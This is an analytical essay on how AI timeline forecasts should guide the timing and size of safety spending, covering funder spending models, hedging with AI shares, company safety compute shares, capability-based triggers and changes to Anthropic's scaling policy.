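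The time needed to build the defences matters just as much. If they take three years to build, the government is already slightly late, but if they take one year, it could wait until late 2028. An official told only that the median is 2035 would probably not start in either case.

As with computing orders, the forecasters should not change their median. Moving it from eight years to five as a precaution would put the 10% date 1.8 years away, which is the right date only if being late is about 30 times as bad as being early.

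Sarma and colleagues recommend erring in the same direction for safety and security policies, which they think should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They argue that being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than developing tests for it too early. They also present a strong case against this view.

### What early preparation costs

Nine times out of ten, the 10% date will pass without anyone needing the defences. In the example above, the finished defences would then go unused for about nine years on average, and someone would have to maintain them and keep justifying their budget during that time.

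False alarms also damage credibility. If ministers remember only that experts told them to be ready by 2029, they may ignore the next warning. Forecasters can limit the damage by always giving the median next to the planning date, so ministers know from the start that 2029 will probably be uneventful.

A more serious cost is money spent before anyone understands the problem. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But he also thinks research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature. His partial solution is to release rough safety practices early and revise them often, as software companies do with new products. This makes early mistakes less damaging, though it suits tests and company rules better than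 laws, which are slow to change.

Sarma and colleagues add that the harm from acting too early is hard to see. Compliance costs can favour large companies over start-ups, and no one can count the research that people never attempted. They also object that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any level of spending. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, an extra $10 million of safety work is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by 0.001 percentage points, and nobody can show whether a project achieves such a small reduction. The 9:1 calculation avoids part of this problem by giving a definite date. It doesn't determine how much to spend by then, so a planner still needs evidence that each project works.

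Choosing suitable projects can reduce the waste from investing in safety too early. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, observes that people see distant problems poorly, which is a reason to leave detailed technical work until later. Setting the direction of a field and helping it grow are worth more early, because their effects build up. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if powerful AI comes soon, while building a community of safety researchers in China is more valuable if it comes late. Some of that slow work still has to start now, before the forecast becomes clear, because a community may take 15 years to build.

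### Models of when to spend

A charitable funder has a choice that a company often lacks, because it can invest its money and spend more later. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, and money for safety is useless afterwards. If the fund grows at a rate r and the yearly chance of arrival is h, waiting a year pays only if

(1 + r) × (1 − h) > 1

A funder should keep saving only if the fund doubles in less time than the median wait for AI. At 8.5% growth, a fund doubles in about eight and a half years, so a funder who expects AI in five years should spend now, while one who expects it in twenty should keep saving.

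The rule is too simple, because a funder who spends everything in one year will run out of good projects, and early research can become obsolete. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that includes both effects. A single funder splits its spending between research and influence over the companies that develop AI. By their main assumptions, the stock of research R changes each year by

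x^0.3 − 0.03R

where x is research spending. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling the year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and the second term means that old research loses 3% of its value a year. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years. The chance of a good outcome depends on both stocks and follows an S-curve, so the first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve a lot and the last ones achieve little again. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the best chance of success, averaged over all possible arrival dates.

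The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| How hard it is to make general AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer also give the lowest figure as 6.5%, a slight inconsistency. Shorter timelines raise spending in every row, most of all when the problem is hard. A funder with plenty of time saves until it can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve, but a funder with eight years can't wait that long. All the rates are above 3% a year, the most that Cook and Corlouer thought the field was spending. The columns apply to forecasts made in 2022, so the first one fits a funder at the end of 2026 who expects general AI around 2034.

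Compared with steady spending of 4% a year, the best spending schedule improves the chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

Most of the model's roughly 40 inputs are guesses. Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes no more. The first to fail was his estimate that the field had $4 billion. He started from $32.3 billion of wealth, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after the model appeared. In the model's sensitivity test, halving the starting money lowers the measure of success by 31%, from 0.317 to 0.219. That loss is about twice the gain from using the best schedule instead of steady spending in the medium case with a 2040 median.

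In Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the model's spending peaks after the most likely date of AI's arrival. A reader found this odd and asked in a comment whether it discredits the model. The result is less strange if the fund is growing quickly, because the larger later budget can outweigh the falling chance that AI has not yet arrived. Cook and Corlouer consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness. A charity's spending schedule hardly matters if universities or companies would solve the safety problem anyway.

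A simpler model gives much lower rates. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline, and a funder who thinks general AI very unlikely this decade should spend nothing yet. One likely reason is that this funder values money left over after AI arrives, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder gives it no value and so has less reason to save. Both models favour faster spending when timelines are short, but their rates differ sevenfold, so neither should determine a budget.

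Money may also buy more safety research later, because AI systems can do some of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 test in which nine AI agents worked on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. A funder would have a good reason to save if this result were typical, but the test covered only one problem, which had a clear score and was chosen by the company that sells the agents.

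### Assets that gain when AI advances quickly

A fund can try to have more money in the scenarios where it needs more. Suppose a safety fund has $100 million and sees a one in four chance of fast AI progress. It can buy AI shares that would rise to 2.5 times their price if progress is fast and halve if it is slow, so their expected return is zero. If the fund puts $40 million into the shares and keeps the rest in cash, it will have $160 million in the fast scenario and $80 million in the slow one. The average is still $100 million. If each dollar does three times as much good in the fast scenario, the expected benefit is 20% higher than from holding only cash.

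The hedge works only if share prices rise with the need for safety work, and they may not. If rivals sell cheap models, most of the gains from AI could go to customers instead of shareholders. Share prices might also rise when investors first expect a dangerous capability, years before it arrives, and fall again before the fund sells. The worst case is an accident that leads governments to halt the training of new models. The shares might then lose half their value even though AI had progressed quickly, leaving the fund with $80 million when it most needed money.

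The fund also has to spend its gains before any AI catastrophe. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would be equally worthless if AI killed everyone.

Much of the future money for safety may already depend on one company's shares. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Employees have also pledged shares to charity. The 5% stake is worth $48 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation it was reportedly considering for its share sale. If a tenth of either amount went to AI safety, it would exceed the $4 billion that Cook had estimated for the entire field in 2022. But the stake could lose value quickly if Anthropic lost its customers to a competitor, and safety researchers who relied on it would be as exposed as those who relied on Bankman-Fried.

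These holdings create a conflict of interest too. A charity with billions in Anthropic shares would lose money from a policy that slowed AI development, even if the policy was good for safety. The public benefit fund will not vote its shares, which limits its power over the company but not its financial interest. A fund can reduce both problems by holding a broad mix of chipmakers, data-centre owners and AI developers, although their values could still all fall together.

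### What companies spend on safety

In September 2026, Anthropic published a rare figure for how much of its compute goes to safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week from 13 to 20 July. Safety's share of the compute for research driven by AI systems was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (making AI behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations among the kinds of work that count as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how AI companies divide their compute.

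The figures may be too low. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Compute is also an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on computers, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. A company could have a large safety staff and a small compute share. The figures also cover only one week, which may be unusual, since a single large training run could change the percentages.

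The Indian Express reported that the draft of Anthropic's prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research, but a rough estimate is possible. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If two-thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, as Tom's Hardware estimated, and 6% of that two-thirds went to safety, then Anthropic spent about $350 million on compute for safety in those six months. That is about 2% of its $16.3 billion in revenue for the period. The estimate leaves out salaries and applies one week's safety share to half a year, so the true figure could easily be twice as high or half as high.

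In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a much larger share, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to learning how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It formed a "superalignment" team for this work and planned to use the compute over four years. OpenAI justified the project with a forecast that such systems could arrive within the decade.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing capacity had tripled every year, 20% of its 2023 capacity would have been 0.7% of its 2026 capacity. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its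 requests for more.

This is one of the few documented cases in which a forecast led to a stated safety budget, and by these accounts most of the budget never reached the researchers. It is only an inference that forecasts influenced Anthropic's 6%. Its leaders expect very capable AI soon, but a one-week snapshot can't show what they would have spent if they expected it in 2050. Anthropic did delay training a powerful model, according to The Indian Express, but because of security concerns about that model, not a forecast about dates.

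### Whether revenue growth funds safety or crowds it out

Anthropic's founders have long argued that safety research needs commercial success. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes their 2023 view that a company can't lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models. Testing whether a training method removes deception requires a model that can deceive, and the most advanced ones are very expensive to train.

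Revenue has since made large budgets possible. At the rate estimated above, Anthropic's safety research uses about $700 million of compute a year. In Cook and Corlouer's medium case with a 2040 median, all charitable funders together should have been spending about $480 million a year in 2022. The two budgets wouldn't cover the same work, since a company has little reason to fund outside critics or research into stricter regulation, but Anthropic's is clearly not trivial.

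Safety research uses the same resources as the work that earns revenue. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is necessary to stay competitive. The public version, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, also warns that new models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Leike complained about compute while OpenAI's revenue was growing severalfold a year.

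Safety can fall behind even if it keeps a constant share of a growing budget, because the growth that pays for it may also shorten the time available. Cook and Corlouer assume that research output rises with spending to the power of 0.3. If the time is halved, yearly spending then has to rise about tenfold (2^(1/0.3)) to produce the same amount of new research. At the most favourable end of their range, an exponent of 0.6, it has to rise a little over threefold. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, which would cover either increase. Growth at the pace of its third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 4.6 times a year, would cover only the smaller one. The exponent is Cook's guess, and AI researchers working in parallel might make extra spending more productive. But some problems have to be solved in sequence, and more money does little to speed them up.

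A fall in revenue could be worse for safety than slow growth, because Anthropic can't easily leave most of its compute contracts but can cut a research team in a week. Safety researchers could use the chips that customers no longer wanted, which would partly offset the harm. But the researchers would still need salaries, so a company that wants its safety work to survive a slump has to protect the staff budget first.

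### Budgets triggered by measured capabilities

A company can avoid guessing when models will gain a certain ability by promising to act once tests show that a model has it. Karnofsky calls these promises if-then commitments. Sarma and colleagues suggest examples for governments, such as revising their plans when AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

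Cook and Corlouer's model suggests that warnings of this kind are valuable. If a "fire alarm" gave funders six months' notice and they could spend a tenth of their money in that time, the model's measure of success would rise by 36%. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, it would rise by 56%. The best rate of spending before the alarm was also higher than it would be with no alarm, so the prospect of a warning does not justify waiting to spend.

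A company that relies on a trigger still needs a forecast, because the trigger has to come early enough for the company to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, and safeguards take a year to build. The table uses METR's doubling times from January 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon that should trigger the work |
|---|---|---|
| 197 days | 3.6 times | 277 hours |
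| 131 days | 6.9 times | 145 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 58 hours |

A cautious planner would choose the lowest trigger. If METR's estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, halving that trigger again to 29 hours would be safer. But METR could reliably measure only up to 16 hours before it added longer tasks in November 2026, so the company might have passed even the 29-hour trigger without knowing.

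Other measures are also incomplete. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies base shared safety standards on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this leaves out the effects of later training, and that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being released almost three years apart. A safety rule based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress between them.

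Experts can also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. Webull reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models did not meet its threshold for automated AI research. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

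The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR attributed 80% of it to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. In one of the models the paper uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling effective labour alone then multiplies the rate of progress by only 1.46, and compute must also double for the rate to double. A rule that counted only the speed-up due to AI might therefore take effect under METR's estimate but not under Tadepalli's, so whoever writes the rule should specify how to calculate that speed-up before the results are known.

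The company also has to keep its promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and earlier versions committed the company to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, weakened that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted in Zvi's post on Anthropic, objects that the new version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

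Anthropic's position has some logic, since a pause by one careful company may let a less careful one take the lead. But under the new version, the promise to pause no longer applies when competition is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Amodei's reply to Calvin lists decisions that cost the company money, including the delay of its Mythos model and the gift of shares. These are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but an outsider can't infer from them what it will do when a model reaches the next threshold. Karnofsky expects companies to revise early commitments and suggests judging them partly by whether they resolve the open questions, but dropping the promise to pause because rivals are close doesn't resolve any question about the risk.

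Rules that bind every company would remove much of this difficulty. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest that governments define thresholds for automated AI research and give companies that exceed them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. To check such a shift, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what each computing job is for and that auditors verify the totals. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company's models would improve more slowly, but it would keep earning revenue and so lose less than in a complete halt. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but think that extra measures could limit the error to about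 6%.

Until such rules exist, a company can make its own trigger more credible by funding the response in advance. It could use the 10% date to decide when to start work that takes years, such as training specialists and building secure data centres. For work it can expand quickly, it could place money with an independent trustee, who would release it when outside testers confirmed that a model had passed the threshold. The money would be available even if revenue had fallen, and the company couldn't spend it on the next model.
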